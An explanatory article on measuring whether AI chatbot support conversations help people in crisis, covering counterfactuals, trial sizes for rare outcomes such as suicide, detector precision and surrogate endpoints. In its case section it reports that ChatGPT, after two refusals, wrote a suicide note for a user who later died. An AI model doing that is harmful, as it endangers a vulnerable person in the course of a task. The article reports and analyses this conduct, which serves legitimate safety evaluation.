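# Measuring whether a supportive AI conversation helped when the outcome cannot be seen

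## What it means for a conversation to have helped, and why the result stays hidden

A supportive conversation is an exchange in which a person in distress seeks emotional support from a human or an AI system. Its outcome is whatever the conversation ought to change for that person afterwards: how distressed they are, whether they harm themselves, whether they recover or die. The company that runs a chatbot seldom learns any of this. Companies and researchers instead use proxies, which are measures that stand in for an outcome nobody can observe. Some ask users for a rating when the chat ends, some grade the transcript, and some check whether the user comes back. A few contact users weeks later or search death records. Two proxies can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same conversation helped.

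### A case

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. In MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), an NPR story, her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described what the people around Sophie had known. In the autumn of 2024, her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and they blamed her job search. Around Thanksgiving she first used the word depression. She moved in with her parents, who helped her find a therapist. Neither her parents nor her best friend knew how bad things were, and according to Reiley, the therapist had no idea she was suicidal.

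She had written about it to ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, which she had set up as a therapist with a prompt from Reddit. The prompt included an instruction not to betray her confidence, Reiley said in RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*. Her family learned of the log, which was nearly 1,800 pages long, about six months after she died, when her best friend looked through her laptop. ChatGPT had suggested professional help and 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. NPR's Chatterjee (2026), in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, found it equally unclear whether she followed the chatbot's other advice.

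OpenAI was in a worse position than the family. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI published six months after the death, described human review only for users who seemed to be planning to harm others. The company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Nothing in that arrangement would have let OpenAI find out what happened to a user. Messages stop when someone dies, but they also stop when someone feels better, switches to another chatbot or loses interest.

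### Helping as a comparison

Chatterjee reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death. Reiley does think that without it, more of her daughter's despair would have spilled over into relationships with real people, and her daughter might be alive. The two views are compatible if "caused" means roughly "was to blame for". The second view is about a counterfactual, what would have happened to the same person without the conversation or with a different one. Statisticians define effects this way.

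Let Y be an outcome for which higher is worse, such as a distress score two weeks after the chat. For a given person, Y(1) is the score if she has the conversation and Y(0) is the score if she does not. The effect of the conversation on her is Y(1) − Y(0), and it helped her if that difference is below zero. A drop in distress after the chat doesn't show that the chat helped, because people tend to seek support when they feel at their worst, and bad spells often pass by themselves. Suppose her distress is 8 out of 10 when she starts the chat and 5 two weeks later. If it would have been 4 without the chat, the effect is 5 − 4 = +1, and the conversation harmed her. The conversation can also help someone whose distress rises from 5 to 7, if it would otherwise have reached 9.

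Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the obstacle here the fundamental problem of causal inference. She either had the conversation or did not, so nobody can ever observe both numbers. Holland described two ways round it. One is to assume that something observable equals the missing number, as a technician may assume that a stable instrument would read today what it read yesterday. Anyone who treats a fall in distress between the start and the end of a chat as proof of help is making that assumption about a person, and in a crisis it is hard to believe. The other way gives up on the individual and estimates an average over a population:

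E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over everyone in the group. The right-hand side does not require anyone to live the same fortnight twice. Some people have the conversation and supply the first average; others go without and supply the second. The two groups have to be alike in every other respect that matters, which is why researchers prefer to assign people by chance.

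An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an invented example of 20 patients, ten of whom would die if all were treated and ten if none were, so the average effect is zero. Yet the treatment would kill six patients, save six others, and make no difference to the remaining eight. A randomised trial would show equal death rates in its two groups, just as it would if the treatment did nothing. A chatbot that encouraged some users to open up to their families, and gave others a reason not to, could produce the same pattern.

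### Compared with what

Holland wrote that an effect is always relative to some other cause. *Causal Inference* explains that "the causal effect of aspirin" means nothing until somebody states the dose, the duration and what the patient does instead. The people who have commented on Rottenberg's case each compare ChatGPT with a different alternative. For Reiley, the alternative is no chatbot, with parents, friend and therapist hearing more. For Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, it is a trained human who can assess the risk and get the person into care. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, compared ChatGPT's replies with those of a clinician, who would start with the suicidal thoughts and go on to why she was keeping them from her therapist. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for her and complied the third time, so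 one can also make an even narrower comparison and ask what a third refusal would have changed. The same months of chat could have been better than nothing but worse than a counsellor or a more careful chatbot.

Trial results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of trials) on adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations across 21 trials. When the control group had an active alternative, the two groups did not differ significantly, and the pooled effect was significantly smaller than in trials whose control group received only information or nothing. The benefit is therefore reasonably well established against a leaflet or a waiting list, but not against another activity that takes up a person's time and attention. Most of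 the chatbots in the review ran on fixed rules, and only three of the 31 studies explored generative models of the kind behind ChatGPT.

*Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, a pilot trial in Hong Kong, randomly assigned 124 people in equal numbers to a chatbot or a nurse hotline. In the chatbot group, the average depression score fell from 5.13 to 3.68 on a 27-point questionnaire, and anxiety fell too. These before-and-after changes, in people whose symptoms were mild on average, don't by themselves show how the same people would have done with the nurses. All 62 people in the chatbot group completed both questionnaires, but only 41 of the 62 in the hotline group did, so any direct comparison leaves out a third of the hotline group.

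*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials of generative chatbots and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.85 to 1.67, so the average benefit is consistent with harm in some settings. The review excluded trials in which the control group also used a chatbot, so it could not examine whether one reply works better than another. Developers do compare replies on benchmarks, but no real person receives those replies. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) uses synthetic conversations and scores how well replies fit a rubric, and it warns that these scores are not evidence that a model is safe or effective for mental health support.

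### Late, rare or unobserved

After researchers choose a comparison, someone still has to find out the outcome, Y. Outcomes stay hidden for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Some outcomes appear only after a conversation has ended. In 2001, the epidemiologist Madelyn Gould of Columbia University began evaluating American crisis lines, where trained people answer anyone in acute distress by telephone, chat or text. Her team found that callers' distress fell significantly during a call, but that about 40% of callers again had some suicidal ideation (thoughts of killing oneself, with or without a plan or intent) in the following weeks. Gould described these findings in a 2020 interview, CUIMC's *Columbia Suicide Research Culminates in New National Hotline Number*. Following up weeks later revealed a recurrence that a measurement at the end of the call could not have detected.

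Other outcomes, such as suicide, are rare. About 48,000 people in the United States died by suicide in 2018, or roughly 15 in every 100,000 residents. This is the base rate, which is how common an event is in a group before anyone intervenes. The rate is presumably higher among people who discuss suicide with a chatbot, but a company that learned what happened to a thousand such users might still find one or two deaths, or none, regardless of what its chatbot did. Waiting longer does little to solve this problem, because measuring an effect on such a rare outcome requires very large numbers of people.

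Some outcomes are common and happen quickly, but nobody is in a position to observe them. One example is whether Rottenberg contacted 988. A call could have followed the chatbot's suggestion within minutes, and calls to the line are common. But OpenAI does not see its users' phone calls, and a counsellor who answers does not know that a chatbot suggested the number unless the caller mentions it. To find out, someone would have to ask the user or match the records of the two services.

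A suicide months after a chat combines all three difficulties.

### One conversation over a year

Suppose a man tells a chatbot late one Sunday that he has been having suicidal thoughts. While he is typing, the only evidence is the transcript. A person or another model can use it to make a de-escalation rating, a judgement of whether the reply lowered the intensity of the crisis. OpenAI lists evaluations, data from real conversations and user research among its tools for finding where risks emerge. At this point, evaluators can in principle identify everyone who brings up suicide, but they already miss people who are suicidal and write only about their insomnia.

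When the chat ends, the service can ask about the user's mood and request a helpfulness rating, which is the user's own judgment of whether the conversation helped or was satisfactory. Only people who stay to the end and feel like answering will respond. When there is no response, the service can't tell whether the user closed the app in anger or left to wake his brother for help.

By the next day, the service's logs show whether he has come back on his own, which is called return contact. If he has, ChatGPT may have some background from "safety summaries", short notes OpenAI developed to keep factual safety context from earlier exchanges. Users who stay away or return under another account disappear from the data. Return is also an ambiguous sign, because people may come back without being helped. Rottenberg went back to ChatGPT for months while her condition got worse.

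After two weeks, a researcher could send him a questionnaire. Such follow-up contact, whether from a researcher or the service, requires his address and permission. This is the earliest point on this timeline when anyone can measure whether his distress has stayed down. The outcomes of people who do not reply remain unknown, and there may be many of them. In 17 of the 31 studies in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, more than a fifth of the chatbot group was lost, even though they had agreed to take part in research.

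After a year, hospital and death records are available. Record linkage, which matches a person's conversation to later medical or death records, can provide information about people who ignored every message, since a death certificate doesn't require a response from them. It works only if the service knows who the user is. It also misses any outcome that leaves no record, so it can't distinguish someone who is alive but miserable from someone who has recovered.

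### Crisis lines as the nearest precedent

Crisis lines had this problem long before chatbots did. A stranger calls, talks for a while and hangs up, and the counsellor doesn't see what happens next. In the United States, a single national number linked 130 local hotlines in 2001. By 2020 the network had about 170 centres, and in July 2022 it moved to the three-digit number 988. Only population records can show how that change affected deaths. A counsellor on the line listens, tries to understand what brought on the crisis, and assesses whether the caller is suicidal now, how far any plan has gone and whether they are alone or intoxicated. The two then discuss what has helped the caller cope before and who could be with them. Gould estimated that for perhaps 60% of callers at imminent risk, counsellors can reduce the danger enough to avoid calling the emergency services.

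The callers resemble the chatbot users who matter most here. Among the roughly 3,000 callers in Gould's early studies, 58% had attempted suicide before and 8% were in the middle of an attempt, although many professionals had assumed that truly suicidal people did not ring hotlines. Later measurement found that only about 20% of callers had followed through on the referrals they got. The federal agency that funds the network then began paying centres to make follow-up calls, and about 80% of the recipients whom Gould's team interviewed said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves. That figure is a weak basis for estimating lives saved, because each person was guessing at their own Y(0), which neither they nor the researchers could observe, and only survivors who agreed to an interview could answer.

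AI services operate on a larger scale than crisis lines. The American crisis line network took about 2 million calls in 2020. MPR News calculated from OpenAI's figures that well over a million people show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT every week. Crisis line staff can try to call back the people they worry about most, but a chatbot's operator could follow up with only a small sample of users this way.

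The other difference is that no trained person is present. A counsellor can ask directly about suicide, write down the answer, ask permission to call again, and send help while the caller is still on the line. Researchers know much of what they do about callers' outcomes because someone on the phone could ask. A chatbot can ask questions too, but no one at the company has to read the answers. OpenAI has since added people at one point in the process. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative. If the software flags a conversation about self-harm, trained reviewers look at it, ideally within an hour, and may send the contact a short message suggesting they check in. The steps OpenAI describes end there, without the contact reporting back on how the person was. Chatterjee said in July 2026 that nobody yet knew whether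 the feature was helping people at risk, and that OpenAI had not shared any data.

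## Rare events: how many people a study needs, and how often a detector is wrong

Studies of rare outcomes such as suicide need many people to distinguish a real effect from chance. If researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot or to no chatbot, the number of suicides in the two groups may differ slightly even when the chatbot has no effect.

### How many people a trial needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a standard formula gives the size of each group:

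n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, n is the number of people in each group, p₁ is the share who have the outcome without the intervention (the base rate), and p₂ is the share the researchers expect with it. The value of z_α depends on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm, meaning an apparent effect that is really chance, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z_β depends on power, the probability of detecting the effect if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80% power. With these values, (z_α + z_β)² is about 7.85. The terms in square brackets measure how much each group's result varies by chance.

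Suppose a chatbot cut suicides by 20%. The American rate is roughly 14.2 suicides per 100,000 people a year, so p₁ is 0.000142 and p₂ is 0.0001136. With these values in the formula, a study would need about 2.5 million people per group, all followed for a year.

Studies of more common outcomes need far fewer people. In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), a trial among outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts, about 3.1% of those in usual care harmed themselves within 18 months. (The abstract gives 3.27%, but its event counts fit 3.1%.) In *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024) found that 7.8% of veterans who had contacted a crisis line and received no letters afterwards attempted suicide within a year.

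| Outcome | Rate without the intervention | Rate after a 20% cut | People per group | Events expected without the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population, 1 year | 14.2 per 100,000 | 11.4 per 100,000 | about 2,490,000 | 353 |
| Self-harm, outpatients with suicidal thoughts, 18 months | 3.1% | 2.48% | about 11,100 | 343 |
| Suicide attempt, crisis-line callers, 1 year | 7.8% | 6.24% | about 4,200 | 328 |

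To detect a 20% cut, a trial needs roughly 350 events in the untreated group. That number barely changes with the base rate, but the number of people needed to produce those events varies almost 600-fold. Researchers who want to use deaths as their outcome therefore tend to study whole regions. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* is the protocol for a trial that also aimed to detect a 20% cut in suicides. The trial covered the province of Noord-Brabant, where 365 people died by suicide in 2017.

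Some suicide-prevention trials are much smaller, usually because their designers expect a much bigger effect. The protocol *Attempted suicide short intervention program for older adults 65+ (ASSIP-OA)* calls for 60 people per group, assuming no one drops out. It assumes that the share of participants who attempt suicide again will fall from 30% to 10%, which is roughly what an earlier trial of the same therapy found. The formula gives nearly the same number, 59. If the therapy cut repeat attempts by 20% instead of two-thirds, the trial would need about 860 people per group, and with 60 it would probably miss the effect.

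A study can also collect more events by following people for longer. *A randomized controlled multicenter trial of post-suicide attempt case management*, a Japanese protocol, planned to follow people for at least 18 months after enrolment ended, so that 518 people per group would yield 296 events.

The figures in the table are also optimistic, because they apply only if everyone offered the intervention uses it. In the outpatient trial, 31% of the people offered care management took an active part. If such a programme cut self-harm by 20% among participants and did nothing for the rest, self-harm across the whole group would fall by about 6%. Detecting that would take about 124,000 people per group, not 11,000. A chatbot trial would have the same problem if many of the people offered the chatbot never opened it.

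A large AI company has enough users for a study with two groups of 2.5 million people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The two groups together would be less than 1% of them. OpenAI could randomly assign each group a different version of a reply, but it would have no way of knowing which users had died.

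### A pilot in which nobody dies

Chatbot pilots are far smaller, so the absence of deaths in one gives a developer little reassurance. The rule of three shows how high the true rate could still be. If each person has a probability p of the event, the chance that none of n people has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. A true rate as high as 3/n is therefore still reasonably compatible with seeing no events among n people.

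If a pilot of 300 users has no suicides, the upper limit on the suicide rate (3/n) is 1%, or 1,000 per 100,000. For a year-long pilot, that is about 70 times the ordinary rate. If the chatbot had no effect and the ordinary rate applied, the expected number of suicides would be 0.04, and the chance of seeing none would be 96%. If the chatbot tripled the risk, that chance would still be 88%. A year-long pilot with no suicides would need about 21,000 users to bring the upper limit down to the ordinary rate.

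The rule also counts only people whose outcome someone has checked. If the developer lost touch with 100 of the 300, the limit rises to 1.5%.

The same pilot becomes informative when the outcome is more common. Among 300 people like the veterans who had contacted the crisis line, about 23 would attempt suicide within a year. A developer who recorded no attempts should first suspect that the pilot had no good way of finding them.

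### How often a detector is wrong

Companies use software to flag users who may be in danger. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the software flags. Specificity is the share of everyone else that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged users who are real cases, and it depends on the base rate as well as the software.

If 150 of 100,000 users (0.15%) are real cases, a detector with 90% recall flags 135 of them and misses 15. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 99,850 users, or about 999 people. Its precision is therefore 135 / (135 + 999), or about 12%. Roughly seven of every eight flagged users are false alarms, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all users correctly.

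Better recall would hardly help, since a detector that missed nobody would have a precision of 13%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would lift precision to 57%, because nearly all the errors come from the much larger group of people who are not in danger. Laboratory tests can easily hide low precision. If half the conversations in a test set were real cases, the original detector would have a precision of 99%.

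Across 800 million weekly users, this hypothetical detector would flag about 9 million people a week, 8 million of them wrongly. No team of human reviewers could read that many conversations carefully. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the messages it has to review.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after the flag. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) to decide when to show a banner with helpline details. It flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios about suicide. A novelist who sees an unnecessary banner loses very little, so the company can tolerate low precision. A false alarm could do more harm if it led to a message to a parent or a visit from the police. *AI and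 Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, notes that people may suffer undue harm when institutions treat them as high-risk after the acute distress has passed. Some people also avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. If chatbot users came to expect the same, some would presumably stop mentioning suicide, and the detector's recall would fall.

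Companies can reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but then they miss more people. ChatGPT's parental alerts may have missed cases in tests described in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026). Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours and that most of the tests had probably ended before then, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). The testers answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations had ever produced a notification.

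These tests are worrying, but they are a poor estimate of recall. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, no alerts on 13 accounts could come from a system that sends a prompt alert in about a fifth of such cases. Testers' messages may also differ from those of teenagers in distress. OpenAI could settle the question with its own data. In August, the Youth AI Safety Institute had already listed how often alerts are missed as something the public did not know.

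A person correctly flagged as at high risk of suicide is still unlikely to die by suicide in the next couple of years. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred high-risk people would. A service that judged its detector by how many flagged users later died would therefore count nearly every flag as wrong, including those that correctly identified someone who needed help.

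### Published estimates of how many users are at risk

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that, in a given week, 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same person can be in both groups. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

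OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially as its definitions, methods and user population changed. It also said that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the numbers. For example, suppose software flags 0.15% of users and catches 90% of real cases. If it never flags anyone wrongly, the true share is 0.17%. If it wrongly flags one user in a thousand, the true share is 0.06%, about a third as many people. OpenAI explained that it tolerates some false positives to get useful recall, but it published neither the precision nor the recall of its detector, so outsiders can't correct the estimates for these errors.

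A prevalence figure depends as much on how the event is defined as on the software that detects it. OpenAI's 0.15% covers explicit signs of planning or intent, so it probably leaves out many people who say they wish they were dead but mention no plan. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health AI, put current thoughts of that kind at level 2 of its scale, below the crisis levels of 3 and 4. The scale's instructions describe such thoughts as common in therapy. Two services with identical users could publish very different prevalence figures if one counted level 2 and the other started at level 3.

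A weekly figure is also hard to convert into a yearly one. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same 1.2 million people came back every week, but over 60 million if they were different people each week.

No large AI company seems to have published a newer estimate. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) still relied on OpenAI's figures from October 2025. Anthropic's account of its suicide and self-harm classifier gives no prevalence, precision or recall. An older Anthropic study of emotional support drew on 4,459,238 Claude conversations from April 2025. The researchers refined their definitions until human and automated labels agreed more than 80% of the time. That check is sensible for a common kind of conversation, but it would be almost useless for suicidal planning, because at a prevalence of 0.15%, software that never flagged anybody would be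 right 99.85% of the time.

### Why deaths among users do not settle the matter

At the American rate of 14.2 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 113,600 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 2,200 a week, if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide risk. The true expected number could be well above or below this, because the users live in many countries and differ in age from the American population, but even half the rate would mean about 57,000 deaths a year. Many people who die by suicide will therefore have used ChatGPT shortly beforehand, just as many will have used a search engine.

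To learn whether ChatGPT raised or lowered the number of suicides, researchers would have to compare the suicide rate among its users with the rate among similar people who did not use it, or who used a different version. Nobody has published either rate. A 1% increase in suicides among users would mean over 1,100 more deaths each year, but comparing the actual total with the expected total could not detect it, because nobody knows the expected total to within 1%.

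Counts of known cases are a poor substitute. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used reported incidents to study how often AI systems encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. It found two matching incidents from 2024 and twelve from 2025, but only six of the twelve were individual cases; three were safety tests and three were general reports. The researchers found no public source with complete data on how many such conversations take place. The rise could reflect more dangerous chatbots, more users or more attention from journalists. A low count isn't reassuring either, because families may never see the chats or may find them only months later, as Rottenberg's did.

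Lawsuits raise the question of whether a chatbot harmed a particular person. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven other parties sued that November. OpenAI replied that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, PolitiFact reported. Prior risk makes it harder to know what would have happened without the chatbot, but it doesn't rule out harm. If conversations doubled the risk of death in a group of people already in danger, about half the deaths in that group would be due to the conversations, even though everyone who died had earlier risk factors. Whatever the death rates are, a transcript can show that a particular reply was dangerous or negligent.

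### Counting several outcomes as one

Researchers who cannot enrol millions of people often use a composite outcome, which counts a person if any one of several events happens to them, such as a suicide, an attempt or an emergency visit. This raises the base rate, so the study needs fewer people. *A community intervention trial of multimodal suicide prevention program in Japan* planned to count both suicides and ambulance journeys after self-harm, and assumed there would be half as many journeys as suicides. In regions with 30 suicides per 100,000 people, that gives 45 events per 100,000 and reduces the required sample by about a third.

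A drawback of a composite outcome is that the most common event dominates the result. In the trial among outpatients with suicidal thoughts, 540 people had self-harm events, and 45 of them died. If one group had 15 deaths and 147 non-fatal events, and another had 30 deaths and 132 non-fatal events, both would have 162 events. The composite would show no difference, although twice as many people had died in the second group.

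Results can also change with which events the composite includes. For one of the programmes in that trial, the hazard ratio (the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in usual care) was 1.29 for all recorded self-harm, 1.34 for self-harm leading to hospital admission or death, and 1.17 when the researchers added injuries and poisonings that doctors had not originally recorded as self-harm. Only the 1.29 was statistically distinguishable from no effect. There were too few severe events for a precise estimate, and the broadest definition probably included accidents that the programme could not have influenced.

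Emergency visits are the most doubtful part of a composite outcome, because a visit can mean that someone got worse or that someone finally sought help. Reger and colleagues compared veterans who were sent caring letters, which are brief supportive messages, after contacting the crisis line with earlier callers who were not. The rates of suicide attempts were almost identical, at 7.7% and 7.8%. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the rate of emergency visits was 11% higher among those who received letters, and they also used more outpatient mental health care. The comparison was not randomised, so the letters may not have caused the difference, but the researchers saw the greater use of care as a sign that letters may help people reach it. Emergency visits outnumbered attempts by about five to one, so a composite of the two would probably have made the letters look harmful.

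A chatbot that persuaded suicidal users to go to hospital could look harmful for the same reason. It might also raise the number of recorded attempts, because some people who would otherwise have stayed at home would tell a doctor what they had done. Researchers can guard against this by reporting each component separately, but they then have as few deaths to analyze as before.

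## When one measure can stand in for another

Researchers who cannot record enough deaths or suicide attempts to study can measure something more common that happens sooner, such as whether people leave a chat calm or how distressed they are two weeks later. But even a measure that predicts deaths or attempts well can lead researchers to choose the worse of two replies.

### Prentice's criteria

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed that a proxy is a valid surrogate only if a test of whether the intervention changes the proxy is also a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. This is stricter than requiring the proxy to correlate well enough with the outcome, which some medical researchers in the 1980s accepted. The standard does not cover the size of the effect.

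Prentice turned the definition into criteria that researchers can check against data. Let Z be the intervention, S the proxy and Y the outcome, such as a crisis in the following year. In a simplified form, without the changes over time that Prentice allowed for, the two main criteria are:

Capture: P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Prediction: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

The vertical bar means "given". The capture criterion requires that, once we know a person's value on the proxy, knowing which intervention they received does not change our estimate of their risk. The prediction criterion requires that the proxy be informative about that risk.

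Capture is much harder to satisfy. In practice, it requires the intervention to affect the outcome only through the proxy. The reason becomes clear if we split the risk under an intervention z according to the proxy:

P(Y | Z = z) = Σ P(Y | S = s, Z = z) × P(S = s | Z = z)

The sum runs over every value s that the proxy can take. If capture holds, the first factor is the same for all interventions, so they can differ in risk only by producing different values of the proxy. For example, if two chatbots left the same share of users calm, the same share of each chatbot's users would later have a crisis.

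The reverse inference, from a change in the proxy to a change in the outcome, also depends on the prediction criterion. Even when that criterion is met, effects on the outcome can cancel out if the proxy has more than two values. A chatbot might move some users from moderate distress to calm and others from moderate to severe distress, leaving the total number of crises unchanged. Prentice added a condition to exclude such cases. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) noted that the criteria match Prentice's definition exactly only for yes-or-no outcomes.

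A proxy may be valid for comparing some interventions and not others. Prentice's example was blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. A distress score might be good enough to compare two wordings of the same advice, but not to compare a chatbot with a crisis line whose counsellors can send help.

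### A calmer chat followed by more crises

Suppose a company randomly assigns 2,000 distressed users to one of two styles of reply and somehow learns who has a crisis in the following year. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Reply style and state at the end of the chat | Users | Later crises | Crisis rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, calm | 700 | 112 | 16% |
| A, not calm | 300 | 78 | 26% |
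| **A, everyone** | **1,000** | **190** | **19%** |
| B, calm | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| B, not calm | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| **B, everyone** | **1,000** | **140** | **14%** |

Style A calms 70% of users and style B calms 60%, but style A leads to five more crises per 100 users than style B. Calm users have fewer crises under both styles, so a company that could see only who was calm would choose style A. Since calm users' crisis rate is 10 percentage points lower, the company might expect the extra calm to prevent one crisis per 100 users.

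In what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, an intervention improves a proxy, and better proxy values are associated with better outcomes, but the intervention makes the outcome worse.

In this example, the prediction criterion holds but the capture criterion fails. Style A carries a risk six points higher than style B among calm users (16% versus 10%), and the gap is the same among users who are not calm. Style A therefore adds six crises per 100 users through something other than its effect on calm, while the extra calm it produces prevents only one. For example, style A might reassure people so thoroughly that they never tell a friend what is wrong, while style B might spend part of the chat helping them work out whom they could call. Measuring calm more accurately, or in a million users, would not correct the company's choice and would only make it more confident in the wrong style.

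*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that capture can fail even when an intervention works entirely through the proxy, if something unmeasured affects both the proxy and the outcome. For example, people with close friends may calm down more easily and also have fewer crises. Part of the link between calm and fewer crises is then due to friendship, which a calming reply doesn't provide. A company that ignored this would overestimate how many crises its calming replies prevent.

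### Drugs that suppressed an arrhythmia

Medicine has a well-documented case of a proxy improving while deaths rose. People who have frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in patients whose arrhythmia caused few or no symptoms.

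By March 1989, the researchers had recruited 2,309 patients and looked for a drug that worked for each of them. One of three drugs suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 patients, whom the researchers randomly assigned to receive that drug or a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were dangerous. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that 56 of 730 patients taking them died over an average of ten months (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

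Every patient who received a drug had already responded to it, as far as the proxy could show, but selecting patients this way did not protect them. A company that used a style of reply only with users who seemed to calm down when given it would be relying on the same safeguard.

Other measures would not have revealed the danger either. The final results in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) show no difference between the groups in non-fatal events such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks. Combining these events with deaths in a single outcome would have made the harm harder to detect. The researchers still did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths, so they could not have known in advance which other measure to add.

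This trial proves that the surrogate paradox occurs in practice, but not that it is common. Prentice also mentioned a milder failure in the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. The intervention reduced participants' blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but did not produce the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease. A chatbot that reliably makes people feel better for an evening and changes nothing else would fail in the same way.

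### Predicting a late outcome from several early ones

One obvious response is to measure more than one thing. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. Their method uses two datasets:

1. In a dataset that records people's background, short-term measures and eventual outcomes, researchers fit a model that predicts the outcome from the other information. This prediction is the surrogate index. They don't need to know who received which intervention.
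2. In an experiment, they record the same background information and short-term measures, and use the model to predict each participant's outcome.
3. They subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treated group. The difference is their estimate of the long-term effect.

If the model is linear, the estimate is the sum of the effects on the short-term measures, each multiplied by that measure's weight. Suppose each extra point of distress after two weeks raises the predicted chance of a later crisis by 2 percentage points, and having told somebody about the suicidal thoughts lowers it by 5. A new reply reduces distress by half a point on average, but also reduces the share of users who tell somebody by 30 percentage points. The predicted effect is 2 × (−0.5) + (−5) × (−0.3) = +0.5 percentage points, or one extra crisis per 200 users. If the company had measured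 only distress, the reply would have looked like an improvement.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California. They treated Riverside County as the experiment and used three other locations to build the index. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. The estimate from an index based on the first six quarters was 6.1 points. The estimate from assuming that the average effect in those quarters would last was 11.7 points, almost twice the true figure. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which examines how technology companies run experiments, calls this kind of shortcut an "autosurrogate".

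This is an impressive result, but it came from a favourable case. The early measures included employment itself, and the first six quarters made up a sixth of the nine-year average the researchers were trying to predict. A person's calm at the end of a chat, by contrast, is not part of the outcome to be predicted, which is whether they stay alive.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI support

The surrogate index gives the right answer if three assumptions hold. A chatbot company can most easily satisfy the assumption that the treated and control groups are comparable, since it can assign replies at random. But the groups may no longer be comparable if the company analyses only users who answer a later questionnaire, because one reply may make some kinds of people more likely to answer.

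Another assumption is surrogacy, Prentice's capture criterion applied to the whole set of short-term measures. It fails if the chatbot changes the outcome through anything the company did not record. A company can log messages and ask about mood, but it often will not know whether a user has stopped confiding in a sister or put off seeing a doctor. Measuring such changes would help, but only if someone thought of them beforehand.

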